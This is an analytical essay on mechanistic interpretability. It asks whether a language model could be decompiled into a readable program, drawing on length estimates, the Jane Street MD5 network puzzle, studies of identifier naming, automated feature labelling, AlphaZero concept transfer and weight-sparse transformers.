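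| Assumption changed | Lines | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 billion | 33,000 |
| 100 billion weights, or 10 trillion | 2 billion, or 200 billion | 3,300, or 330,000 |
| 0.2 bits per weight, or 20 | 2 billion, or 200 billion | 3,300, or 330,000 |
| 1,000 bits per line, or 10 | 2 billion, or 200 billion | 3,300, or 330,000 |
| 3,000 lines an hour, or 30 | 20 billion | 3,300, or 330,000 |

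Some of these values are unrealistic. A weight stored in 16 bits can't hold 20 bits of information. The measured range of 0.8 to 3.6 bits per weight gives 8 to 36 billion lines. A line with 1,000 bits would be about 400 characters long, and someone who reads 3,000 lines an hour is skimming.

A decompiled model could have only millions of lines, as one might guess from other large software, but the published measurements point to a program about a thousand times longer. For the program to have 20 million lines, there would have to be a tenth as many weights, a tenth as many bits per weight and ten times as many bits per line. One person could then read it in a little over three years, if they also read ten times faster.

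The estimate could be too low as well as too high. The 2-bit figure covers only the minimum needed to store the information, and a program that people can follow is usually longer because it includes repetition and explicit detail.

### Facts in tables

Much of the program might not need reading. If a model stores the founding dates of 100,000 schools and journals, a decompiler could put them in a table and add a short function that looks them up. A person could read the function and check a few rows without reading the whole table.

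Bojie Li gives some evidence that skills, unlike facts, can fit into far fewer weights than developers first used for them. He points out that a founding year could be almost any year since 1500, so storing it takes about 9 bits however well a model is designed. He also gave 93 models with public weights about 1,400 questions on obscure subjects. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, however, a 2026 model with 7 billion weights can match a 2023 model with 70 billion.

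This is encouraging, because it suggests that the extra weights in the largest models mostly store facts. Li divides a model's weights into those for facts, for procedures such as reasoning, and for language, but he does not estimate the size of any group. There seems to be no published measurement of this split in a frontier model, and the amount left to read depends heavily on it. If facts take up 90% of the 20 billion lines, 2 billion lines remain to be read. At 99%, 200 million lines remain, which would take about 330 years to read. The remainder falls to 10 million lines only if facts take up about 99.95%.

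Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, under 1% of the 2 trillion bits in the calculation. But there are many obscurer facts. Bojie Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion weights. So there are enough facts to fill a frontier model, though this doesn't show that one is actually filled with facts.

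The line between facts and procedures is also hard to draw. In GPT-2, a web address turns on a certain feature unless Twitter is mentioned. This rule is neither a fact about the world nor a step in a general procedure. The same is true of the many small rules in Lillicrap and Kording's Go example, and putting them in a table would not show a reader how they interact. If a large part of a frontier model consists of such rules, they would stay in the code that people have to read.

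An inspector couldn't ignore the tables either, because a phrase that triggers dangerous behaviour might take up a single row. If the inspector checked 3,000 random rows and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one row in a thousand is bad, but that would still allow up to 20 million bad rows in a table of 20 billion. Sampling can show that a table is mostly accurate, but it can't rule out rare exceptions. A computer could search every row if someone could specify what to search for.

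### Linux and Cyc

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had roughly 40 million lines in early 2025, so the estimated program is about 500 times as long. Reading the kernel at 300 lines an hour would take one person 67 years. Developers manage because each works on a small part. More than half of the kernel consists of drivers for particular devices, and someone who repairs a network driver can ignore the ones for graphics cards. Developers can also read the comments and ask whoever wrote the code. This weakens Olah's hopeful comparison with compiled operating systems, because reverse engineering one recovers a design that people deliberately kept manageable.

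Cyc is closer to a language model in what it contains. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense in a logical language, and over the following decades his team built up tens of millions of assertions, largely by hand. A simple one looks like this:

```
(#$capitalCity #$France #$Paris)
```

People chose the names in Cyc, so a newcomer can often guess what a line means. As a collection of separate statements, it is probably about as readable as anything of its size could be.

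Cyc is harder to understand as a whole. Lenat's team couldn't keep so many assertions consistent with one another, so they divided them into contexts called microtheories, each of which only has to be consistent internally. In one context there are no vampires, while in another, about fiction, Dracula is a vampire. Cyc answers a question by chaining together assertions that different people may have written years apart. Someone who has read each of those assertions can still be surprised by the conclusion, so in practice people have to run Cyc to find out what it will conclude. Good names made the individual assertions readable but not the whole program, and Cyc has only a small fraction of the lines estimated for a frontier model.

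Cyc also gives a weak hint about how long a program for language has to be. After decades of work, it could not converse the way today's language models do. Perhaps tens of millions of rules aren't enough. Or Cyc may have had enough rules but of the wrong kind, since exact logical statements leave out most of the information about how likely things are.

### The case against a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with only a small amount of information at a time. They doubt that anyone could reduce the model to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If this were possible, they argue, developers could presumably make the model itself far smaller and would not have needed such a complex system.

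They support this by citing a 2018 interview in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Programmers tried for decades to write such rules by hand, with little success, so the remark has some force. But their failure shows only that such rules are hard for people to find. A decompiler would start from a network that already works, and it might recover rules that nobody had thought of.

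The comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph also leaves open whether the program would be readable. A terabyte is about a billion times the size of a paragraph, and a useful program could have any length in between. No one can hold the whole Linux kernel in mind at once, but a team can still divide the work and keep notes. The argument rules out only an explanation that one person can take in at a sitting, and global readability requires much less than that.

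File size is a poor measure of a program's length. A trillion weights stored in 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, but at 2 bits of knowledge per weight they contain only 250 gigabytes of knowledge. The number of weights is also a poor guide. Huang and colleagues reduced one transformer's sixteen-million-line translation to three lines, and a model with a trillion weights trained on the same counting task could have a similarly short program. Conversely, some translations of the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed must be exponentially longer than the network. The relevant length is that of the shortest program that behaves as the model does, but mathematicians have proved that no general method can compute it. Failing to find a short program is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

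The worked estimate has the same weakness. It assumes that a frontier model uses the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured and that all the stored information matters. These assumptions would hold if the data were incompressible, but a model that has learned mostly general patterns could have a much shorter program.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument is harder to answer. They grant that researchers can compress a model greatly by keeping its core features, but say that this discards the long tail of edge cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those cases account for much of a model's complexity and often involve the greatest risks. Evidence from small models supports them, since both the three-line counting program and Hayes and colleagues' attention programs could score well while missing exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that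 asking people to explain something encourages them to look for general patterns, so they may overlook exceptions. People reading a tidy decompiled program might overlook exceptions for the same reason.

They conclude that researchers should work from the top down, by studying patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, much as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of competing approaches. The top-down approach also doesn't solve the problem of edge cases, because a pattern that tracks honesty on ordinary inputs could fail on a rare one. A description of these patterns leaves out even more detail than a pruned program does.

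### Understanding the engine

Some researchers think this debate about completeness has started too early. Bushnaq addresses the same trade-off between an explanation's accuracy and its length, though he was not replying to Hendrycks and Hiscott. He writes that he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs to know how a combustion engine works, not to have every plate and cable in the car described. Similarly, Bushnaq would like a sketch of a Python program that could talk and that he could write himself, without training anything.

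Such a sketch could be short even if a full decompilation had 20 billion lines. It wouldn't have to include the capital of every country or match GPT-4 on any particular sentence. The bits-per-weight results don't rule this out, because they measure how much a model stores, not how many principles it uses.

It is less clear whether the sketch exists. One person who replied to Bushnaq doubts that language models have "key internal gears", and guesses that a short sketch would explain disappointingly little and that an illuminating program might exist but would be tremendously complex. Work on addition gives some support to both Bushnaq and this person. The idea of numbers on dials is a real principle that fits in a few lines, but it doesn't predict GPT-J's mistakes.

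Even if Bushnaq got his sketch, people would still need to inspect the program itself. A mechanic who understands combustion engines knows why cars move, but still has to look at a particular Corolla to find out whether its brakes work. Knowing the principles makes the inspection much quicker, because the mechanic knows which parts matter and what they should look like. For a language model, the principles might help inspectors tell which of the 20 billion lines are routine and which need a closer look. But they would not reveal a hidden rule for one rare phrase, because such a rule wouldn't violate any principle of how language models talk.

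Others in the thread suggest trying this on a much smaller model. One transformer trained on the TinyStories collection has a single block and 21 million weights, and writes grammatical but rather incoherent children's stories. One commenter expects a working decompiler to turn a model of about this size into "tens to hundreds of megabytes of spaghetti", or 250,000 to several million lines at 40 characters a line. The method used above for a frontier model gives about 420,000 lines, which one person could read in eight months. That reader could then say how much of the program was tables, how much was procedure, and whether reading it had helped to predict what the model would write.

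## A network that computes MD5: reading code without variable names

A reading speed of 300 lines an hour applies to ordinary code, where variables have names like `price` or `username`. In a program decompiled from a trained network, the variables may be numbered rather than named, so readers have to work out what each one stands for. A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows how hard this can be, even when every weight in the network is a whole number.

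### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2025, Jane Street published a neural network, including its weights, and asked readers to find out what it did. The network took a short text as input and returned 0 for almost every text, including the example "vegetable dog". The firm advised readers only to start with the last two layers, and it wasn't sure anyone could solve the puzzle.

Its later blog post describes how a university student named Alex did so. He saw immediately that the weights were integers, which meant that someone had designed the network by hand to carry out a specific computation, rather than training it.

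Alex could read the last two layers. They compare sixteen numbers from the rest of the network with sixteen fixed targets. For a number $v$ and its target $x$, they compute

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(v-x-1)-2\operatorname{ReLU}(v-x)+\operatorname{ReLU}(v-x+1),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. If the target is 100, then 100 gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, while 104 gives 3 − 8 + 5 = 0. Every other whole number also gives 0. The final neuron adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so it is positive only if all sixteen numbers match. Alex now knew what the network was checking for, but not how it turned a text into those sixteen numbers.

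He spent hours looking for readable pieces in the remaining layers and found none. He then converted the whole network into a system of equations and gave it to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all the equations. The solver ran without finishing, so he began to simplify.

In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the nodes only passed a number along unchanged, so he could remove them. He also merged nodes with identical inputs and dropped ReLU steps that could never receive a negative number. These changes reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 without altering what it computed, but the solver still didn't finish.

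Alex next worked out which values each node could take, which for many nodes were only 0 and 1. This let him restate the network as a logic problem, with a true-or-false variable for each possible value of each node, such as "node 512 equals 1". The problem had 200,000 variables. A day of automatic simplification reduced them to 20,000, but no further, and he still didn't know what the network did.

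Alex then thought about how the puzzle's maker would have designed it. An interesting puzzle would need a function that no solver could run backwards, such as a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a fixed-length string of bits. Anyone who has only the string must find the text by guessing. Alex had also noticed that the layer widths repeated exactly, in 32 periods of 48 layers. He asked ChatGPT whether any common hash function used 32 blocks of computation and learned that nearly all of them did.

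This clue was weaker than it sounds, because programmers usually write MD5, the function Alex was looking for, as 64 steps. To settle the question, he gave the network some texts, computed several kinds of hash for the same texts with ordinary software, and compared the results with the numbers arriving at the last two layers. Of the common hash functions he tried, only MD5 matched.

He could then read the rest of the network. An ordinary implementation of MD5 has named variables, so he recorded each variable's values while the program hashed a text. He then searched the 32 blocks for neurons with the same values. Some groups of neurons matched a variable exactly, and others contained intermediate results.

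He used these names to track down a bug that Jane Street had not put there on purpose. The network gave the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. He traced the error to the first seven layers, which compute the length of the text in bits and store it as four bytes. A byte can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so a length of 384 should be stored as 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 + 1 × 256 = 384). The network stored it as 384, 0, 0, 0.

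Finding the bug took two days and didn't help with the puzzle. Alex eventually found the answer by hashing pairs of English words until one pair gave the sixteen targets. According to another solver's account, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), the pair was "bitter lesson", the title of a well-known essay about AI.

### A short program that nobody recognised

MD5 can be written in well under a hundred lines of Python, so the network had a short, readable equivalent, but Alex's simplifications didn't produce it. They removed redundant nodes but couldn't reveal that a certain group of the remaining nodes formed a single number, or that this number was one of the variables in MD5. Alex needed to have the concept of MD5 already to recognize this.

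He also needed it to recognise the bug. Someone who doesn't know what the network is for would see storing 384 in a byte as just another thing it does. An inspector reading a decompiled language model would have the same problem, since a rule can look wrong only to someone who knows what the surrounding code should do.

The puzzle is only one case, and part of the difficulty was specific to hash functions. Cryptographers designed MD5 to be hard to reverse, so a solver would also have failed to reverse a tidy, fully labelled version. Alex's failure to find legible circuits by hand is better evidence about readability, though a more experienced person might have found some. Solving the puzzle also didn't require reading the whole network. The other solver took the targets from the second-to-last layer and tried a few likely phrases, ignoring the more than 2,700 layers between the input and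 that layer, although he too had to know that the function was MD5.

A frontier model would be harder to read in most respects. The puzzle network had whole-number weights and 32 repeated blocks, was designed for a purpose, and computed a function that anyone can look up. Alex identified the function by checking a few known candidates, much as Huang and colleagues' method checks a matrix against its library. This approach fails if the right function isn't among the candidates.

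### How much names help programmers

Experiments with programmers measure a narrower benefit, which is how much a good name helps when the reader already understands the thing it names. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017) timed 72 professional C# developers as they searched for mistakes in functions of about 15 lines. Each function had three versions, identical except that the names were full words (`request`), abbreviations (`rqs`) or single letters. Every developer worked with all three styles, on different functions, so that no style would seem slower just because slower readers had been given it.

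The paper illustrates the idea with the last line of a login function:

```
return u == u1 and p == u1
return username == user and password == user
```

Both versions compare the password with the stored username, which is a mistake, but it is much easier to see in the second.

With full words, developers found an average of 0.78 mistakes per minute, about 19% more than the roughly 0.65 they found with abbreviations or letters. Abbreviations were no better than letters. The average gain from full words was about a third of the standard deviation of the gain between developers (a standardised effect size of 0.32). If the gains follow a bell curve, about 63 developers in 100 would be faster with words. The naming style made no measurable difference when developers only had to find a missing bracket or semicolon, so full words seem to help people understand what the code does.

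Two features of the study's design probably make the benefit look smaller than it would be for a decompiled network. A comment above each function explained its purpose and the meaning of every variable, even when the variable names were single letters. Hofmeister and colleagues also excluded people who needed more than three attempts or spent over ten minutes on a function. The study therefore measured how quickly people understood the code, and gives little evidence of whether they could understand it at all.

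A similar experiment, *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, had 88 Java developers look for mistakes and found that they were about 14% faster with longer, more descriptive names. But Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021) summarises research in which changing the variable names made no significant difference to how well people could modify a function. In a survey from the same research, programmers strongly associated certain letters with certain meanings, so a letter like `i`, conventionally used for a counter, is itself informative.

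A gain of a fifth would help on a large software project, but it would make little difference to a reading time of 33,000 years. None of these experiments tested readers in the position Alex was in before he thought of MD5, with no idea what any variable meant and no comments to consult.

### McDermott's test

A name can also give a reader more confidence in code than is justified. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for using such names when their programs were still written by hand. His examples, which the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes from an essay by Melanie Mitchell, include UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to show, and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could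 still persuade anyone that it understood something. Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples. A program of the time might represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind as `IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)`. If someone renames the second symbol, the line becomes `IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)`, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious". If they rename the first symbol too, the line shows only a link between two arbitrary symbols. The rest of the meaning came from the reader's knowledge of English.

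The test works just as well on Cyc. Its statement about the capital of France could become `(G12 G7 G3)`. If someone made the same replacements everywhere, Cyc would still reach the same conclusions, but people would have trouble following them.

A decompiled network starts out as McDermott recommended, with numbers in place of names, and the risk arises when someone adds names. Alex's names for the MD5 variables pass the test because he matched the variables to neurons by their values, which agree whatever the variables are called. Researchers who name the features of a language model usually have much weaker evidence.

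### Labels written by language models

Researchers have millions of features to name, so they use language models to write most of the labels. An explainer model reads short texts and writes a label for a feature. In *Group-SAE* (2024), a typical example, it read twenty texts of 32 tokens each, ten that activated the feature and ten chosen at random. A scorer model then uses the label to predict when the feature will be active on other texts. If the predictions are good, the researchers accept the label.

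There are several ways to test the predictions, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains the most common ones. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the feature is active in it. In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones the label describes. An older method, simulation, asks for a prediction of the feature's activity at every token and measures how well it correlates with the real activity. For the tests with yes-or-no answers, researchers often use balanced accuracy:

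$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of active examples accepted}+\text{share of inactive examples rejected}\big).$$

A scorer that guesses at random gets 50%.

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank" only in passages about rivers, and the explainer labels it "the word bank". The label does well in fuzzing, because the word is correct wherever the feature is active. It does worse in detection, because the scorer also accepts passages about money. If a label scores much higher in fuzzing than in detection, the explainer has probably identified the right word but missed the context.

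In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the feature labels had a median accuracy of 75% in detection and 76% in fuzzing, similar to earlier results. When the scorer predicted that a feature was active, it was right 85% of the time, but it missed 36% of the cases where the feature was active. The explainer was given only the examples that activated each feature most strongly, so its labels often didn't cover examples that activated the feature more weakly.

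Errors of this size add up when a reader combines several variables. If a line of code uses three features and each label gives the right prediction 75% of the time, all three predictions are right only 42% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Some labels are also too vague to be wrong. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter out poor labels before training, and its instructions warn against "things", "terms", "important words" and broad comma-separated lists. The model is also instructed to reject features that respond to several unrelated meanings. Even a good explainer could not find a short name that fits such a feature.

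### Scoring a label without reading it

High scores can also be misleading. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features and their labels. For each example of an active feature, the site cuts out a 17-token window centred where the feature is strongest, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of these examples.

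Chen tried a rule that accepts an example whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label. On 500 randomly chosen features from the smallest GPT-2, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, while language models given the labels averaged 83.8%. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks in the inactive examples were actually at random positions, the rule would score 88.0%, and its advantage over the language models could be due to chance.

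The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut. They rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But if a rule can pass the test without using the label, passing is weak evidence that the label is right.

Chen also built a fairer test from passages of ordinary text, cut at random so that the position of the peak provided no clue. A commercial scorer called Jev predicted the activity of 49 features with an average correlation of 0.33. When Chen shuffled the labels, the correlation fell to 0.01, so the real labels contain information about the features. Still, a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity. Some of the shortfall may come from Jev rather than the labels, since an open model with 8 billion parameters reached only 0.19 on the same kind of text.

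Even a label that passed a perfect version of this test would not describe how the rest of the network uses the feature. Chen cites earlier work in which explanations of neurons scored well but misdescribed the neurons' causal role. In a decompiled program, having only such a label would be like knowing when a variable is true without knowing which lines use it.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

The labelling method also assumes that a suitable phrase exists. An explainer writes in English, so if a feature represents something that people have no word for, the explainer will presumably name the closest concept that has one. That label could even score fairly well, which would hide the mismatch.

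Chess is good for studying this because people have spent centuries naming its ideas, and programs have long played it better than any person. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Most of its ideas may still be familiar to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and its internal activity in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

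Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers took a continuation that it preferred and a worse one that it had also considered, and recorded the network's activity after each move, $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$. They then searched for a direction $v$ with

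$$v\cdot z_t^{+} > v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{at every step } t,$$

while keeping as many entries of $v$ as possible at zero. Such a direction stands for something that is consistently more present in the preferred plan. To make it less likely that they had picked up an accident of one comparison, the researchers included several worse continuations, branching off at different moves.

Most of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions involving that concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct each remaining concept better than patterns from human games could. This eliminated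 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

The researchers taught 13 of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster got a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four chess puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

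| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 puzzles out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The grandmasters never saw a name for any concept, and one of the published examples shows why naming one would have been hard. In the first puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The extra pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of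 White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by placing one's own pieces better. That description could apply to many chess plans, and they admit that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common.

An automatic label that described the concept this way would have the same fault as "things" or "important words". But the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two, so people may be able to learn a variable from examples even if nobody can define it in a sentence.

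### What the grandmasters learned

The evidence for this is thin. No comparison group studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers had used such a comparison when they taught the earlier version of the network. The grandmasters might just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level already do so. The second set of puzzles might also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided a small number of puzzles at random.

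The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would probably still be more than chance, but by a much smaller margin. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

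The study also leaves open what kind of understanding the grandmasters gained. Finding AlphaZero's move in half of the new positions is well short of predicting its behaviour, and the study didn't test whether they could tell when the concept did not apply. A variable's name would be of little use to a reader who couldn't tell when the variable was on and when it was off.

Schut and colleagues suggest that a new concept may need a new term. Chess players have coined such terms before, and a reader who had learned a concept from puzzles could just as well call it G1073. McDermott would have appreciated that name, because it would carry no meaning beyond what the reader had learned from the examples. But a reader who opens an unfamiliar program can usually guess what `username` means, and would have to spend time studying a set of examples to learn each symbol like G1073.

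The chess study had unusually favourable conditions for this kind of learning. Its students were among the best players in the world, and every puzzle had a definite answer, so they could check whether they had understood. A reader studying a feature in a language model could look at texts that activate it and try to predict which other texts will, as the automatic scorers do. But there may be no experts on the subject, and if the feature combines several conditions that nobody has thought to combine before, the reader might need many examples to learn when it activates.

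## Sparse networks: whether the program would divide into modules

A reader who has learned what a variable like `G1073` stands for still has to find out which other lines use it. In a well-built program, usually only a few lines do, because programmers divide their code into modules, parts that a person can understand with little knowledge of the rest. If a decompiled model divided into modules as the Linux kernel does, its length would matter much less.

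Suppose a program consists of 1,000 short functions. If any function can affect any other, a reader has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to think about. Now suppose the same functions form 50 modules of 20, and each module affects the others only through a single channel. That leaves 190 pairs inside each module and 1,225 pairs of modules, or 10,725 in all. The gap widens as the program grows:

| Functions | Pairs without modules | Pairs with modules of 20 |
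|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 10,725 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 23,950 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 219,750 |

A very long program also needs modules inside modules. If each module has 20 parts, eight levels are enough for 25.6 billion lines, a little more than the earlier estimate for a frontier model. A reader could get from the top to any line by reading 160 descriptions, if the descriptions are accurate and the parts have few hidden effects on one another.

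A trained network may not divide into modules. Programmers write modules because they have to maintain their code, whereas training rewards only good predictions. Every block of a transformer also reads from and writes to the same residual stream, which makes the network resemble a program in which all the variables are global. In the smallest GPT-2, each MLP neuron reads all 768 numbers in the stream and writes to all 768, so it has 1,536 connections.

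### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove most of those connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style transformers, usually with eight blocks, on Python code. Training starts with a dense network. After every step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't draw on a concept that is spread over hundreds of entries in the residual stream, so training pushes the model to keep each concept in one place.

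The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it follows a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

For each task, an automatic search looks for the smallest part of the model that can do it. The search freezes as many nodes as possible at their average value, where a node is a single neuron or a single number that an attention head or MLP reads or writes. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit for that task. The circuit normally has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

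Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's. When the researchers removed only a task's circuit, the rest of the sparse model did badly on that task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. As a program, with the numbers simplified, it would look something like this:

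```
is_quote[j]   = 1 if token[j] is (" or (' else 0
quote_type[j] = +1 if token[j] is (" ; -1 if token[j] is ('
found         = quote_type, averaged where is_quote is 1
answer        = ") if found > 0 else ')
```

Two neurons in the first MLP compute the first two lines. One is active on both opening tokens, and the other is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. The first neuron determines where a head in a later attention layer attends, and the second determines what the head copies. For the text `print('hello`, the head attends to `('` and copies a negative number to the final position, so the model closes the string with a single quotation mark.

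Taken literally, this program would have trouble with a text containing both kinds of opening token, because the head would average a positive and a negative number. Gao and colleagues claim only that the mechanism explains how the model closes strings in their task. The full model may well have other circuits for harder cases.

A second circuit determines whether to end a list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, so its output is larger inside a nested list. A later head converts this output into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested. Huang and colleagues' program for nested brackets used a similar method, also working with proportions instead of counts.

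Anyone who understands this circuit can predict a mistake. In a very long list, the opening brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average falls and the model should close a nested list with only one bracket. When the researchers tested this, the complete, unpruned model made that mistake. They also made it add an extra bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. This is good evidence of global readability, though only for one small behaviour.

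### Circuits and modules

A small circuit isn't necessarily a module, because the search freezes everything outside the circuit. It therefore measures how much of the network a task needs, but not how much else is connected to that part. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. To learn what else the model does with its quotation detector, a person would have to follow the other 32. That is still far fewer than the 1,536 connections of one neuron in GPT-2, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a person could understand this circuit without starting from a task.

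They are less hopeful about the bracket circuit. Their diagram of it has four connections, but its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model. Components they left out of the description to keep it simple add another 1,217. The researchers studied three circuits closely, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

A sparse network also doesn't necessarily divide into modules. If each of a million people has ten friends chosen at random, the network is extremely sparse, but it has no separate communities, and a rumour can reach almost everyone within a few steps. We can't tell from the size of a task's circuit whether a network is like this or has real modules.

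### Circuits that the search invents

Jacob Drori repeated the main comparison with models trained on simple stories in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the third gave mixed results. He then asked whether the circuits described what the models really do.

In one test, Drori replaced a real task with a nonsense one. The real task was to choose the right pronoun, such as "she" for Rita later in a sentence that starts "when Rita…". Drori had the search look instead for a circuit that produces "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A model would have no reason to do this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, but the nonsense circuit was still small enough to be mistaken for a real discovery.

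Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two names in the search examples always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. If both names are male, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her". The model was right 81% of the time when the genders matched, so it can't have been relying on the second rule alone. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that were wrong nearly every time on these sentences. Someone inspecting one of those circuits would find a clear rule that the model doesn't follow.

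Drori set inactive nodes to zero instead of to their average, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. He writes that with averages, even choosing a pronoun took about 100 nodes. He objects to the search and doesn't think his objection counts against sparse training.

One way to avoid the search is to read individual weights without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python test that picks out those places. They restored the weight only where the test was true. They counted a test as successful if this repaired at least three-quarters of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else repaired at most a quarter. One weight in a model trained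 on stories, for example, matters mainly around words like "called" and "shouted".

Short descriptions of when a weight matters reliably passed testing on fresh text for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and about 10% in a sparse model of Drori's. They passed for 1.5% of the weights in a dense model with the same design as Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training therefore makes single weights much easier to describe, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no short description that reliably passed. Where a description did pass, a reader would still have to work out what the weight does.

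### A thousand times the computing power

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. A three-month training run would take 25 to 250 years on the same hardware. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On the Nvidia H100, the circuits for this are about sixteen times as fast as the rest of the chip, and scattered zeros prevent a program from using them efficiently. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce this requirement, but they think that sparse models of this kind can never match the efficiency of dense ones. They have also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

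For this reason, they don't propose to build frontier models this way. In a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says they accept the downside of having to train a new model because it makes the circuits so clean.

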